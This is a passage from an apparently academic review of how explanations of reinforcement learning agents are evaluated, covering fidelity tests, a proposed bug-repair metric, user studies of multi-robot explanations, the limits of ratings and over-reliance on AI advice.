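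The word "objective" can also cause confusion. In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) reserve it for measures that involve no people, so they count task prediction as subjective. They object that the results of such tests can vary with participants' skill, and that relying too heavily on human evaluation may shift the focus to how persuasive an explanation is. One of their measures hides the features that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the agent's action changes. This tests the explanation's fidelity to the agent, but a faithful explanation can still confuse its readers.

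### Repairing a broken agent

None of the debugging measures above requires anyone to fix the agent. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose to test explanations by whether they help with a repair. The researchers would introduce a known fault into an agent, provide one method of explanation, and measure how well the agent performs after the repair:

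score = (repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken).

If a healthy agent earns 100 points, the broken one 40 and the repaired one 85, the score is (85 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.75. Someone might have fixed the agent without any explanation, so the researchers would subtract the score people achieve without one.

In one planned fault, a treasure-hunting agent has a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. A large treasure worth 10 points and five steps away would then add only 10 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.02 to the agent's expected return, while a small one worth 1 point and one step away would add 0.3. The agent therefore settles for small treasures nearby. An explanation that it "went left to get the small treasure" would be true but would not help anyone find the fault. Rachum and colleagues expect at least one explanation method to make repairs worse in some cases by drawing attention to a symptom like this.

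The proposal has no results yet. A language model would carry out the repairs because testing people would be much slower and more expensive. However, an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person. The planned methods include reward decomposition and decision trees but no action influence models. Adding one would be informative, since a causal graph of the environment should help more with faults in the environment than with faults in the agent's learning process.

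### When scores and ratings both rise

Ratings and performance can agree. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) measured both in two studies of robot teams. Each robot follows its own policy and sees only its immediate surroundings, so the order in which the team completes its tasks can vary. The paper's method identifies which tasks must come before others and which only might. For example, it can explain that robots 2 and 4 can complete task C only after task A, and that task B may also need to come first. The baseline combines separate descriptions of the robots and leaves out anything uncertain.

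The first study tested summaries of the team's behaviour on 20 people, each of whom used both methods. On average, they answered significantly more of the 6 questions correctly with the new summaries (4.25) than with the baseline (3.10). But of seven ratings, including understanding, satisfaction and trust, only completeness was significantly higher (p = 0.04). If people had no preference and the seven ratings were independent, there would still be about a 30 per cent chance of at least one significant difference. The researchers told participants how accurate their answers had been before asking for ratings, which should have brought the ratings closer to the scores, yet the ratings differed little between the two methods.

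The second study is the clearest case here of ratings and understanding improving together. It tested answers to "when", "why not" and "what next" questions on 21 people. This time participants answered significantly more questions correctly for all three types, and they rated the new explanations significantly higher on all seven scales.

The difference between the explanations was also unusually easy to notice. One question asked participants to select every task that could follow after a robot had checked the stairs. The new explanation listed the tasks that would come next and those that might. The baseline listed only those that would, so people who relied on it would miss part of the answer. If participants again learned their scores before giving ratings, they may have rated the explanations partly by how well they had done. Ratings may therefore be a good way to detect that an explanation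 lacks something people need for a task, but a poor way to detect subtler differences, such as the one between the two kinds of summary.

### What ratings are good for

Even if ratings are a poor measure of understanding, they can show whether people are likely to use an explanation. Participants in the goal study learned more from the reward summary than from the next-action sentences but found it harder to use. Developers who saw only the accuracy scores might release the summary without realising that many users would ignore it.

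Ratings are also needed to find out whether people are overconfident. Gyevnar and Towers, who argue for objective measures, recommend collecting ratings as well because a confident user with false beliefs about an agent may be worse off than someone who saw no explanation. Schuff and colleagues describe the opposite mismatch in education, where students in classes with active exercises learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less. Test scores alone would have shown that the classes worked, but not why students might resist them.

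*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports that common automatic measures of counterfactual explanations matched people's ratings only weakly, and that combining several measures did not reliably help. Researchers who want to know what people think of an explanation therefore have reason to ask them directly, though the answers still wouldn't show what people had understood.

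### Relying on a system that is wrong

A convincing explanation can do harm if it leads people to accept a system's mistakes, which researchers call over-reliance. Researchers cannot detect over-reliance from trust ratings alone, so they also have to observe behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, measured both how often participants chose to use an AI system's predictions and how willing they said they were to rely on it.

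People overseeing a reinforcement learning agent often have to decide when to take over. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) considers a person who can interrupt an agent and act in its place. This person will intervene too rarely if they overestimate the agent's ability to cope, and needlessly if they underestimate it. The paper proposes, but does not show, that explanations could improve these decisions.

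Experiments on computer advice suggest that explanations can make people more likely to follow advice without making them better at spotting mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The rate at which they overrode wrong advice fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Taking both figures at face value, explanations would improve decisions overall whenever more than about a third of the advice was correct, but only because people agreed with the advice more often.

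The effect of explanations depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that adding an explanation to a prediction raised confidence but not accuracy in one reasoning task. In another, which used questions from the American law school admission test, explanations from a language model led to the highest rates of agreement with correct answers and recovery from wrong ones.

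Some of this variation may be due to whether people can check the explanation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contained.

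None of these experiments involved a reinforcement learning agent, but they suggest that causal explanations would be safer to rely on if users could check them. A user has no way to check the claim that the army is below "the optimal number 18" and may simply defer to it. But the user could check a claim that the agent would have built barracks if it had five soldiers or fewer, by watching what the agent does in that situation.
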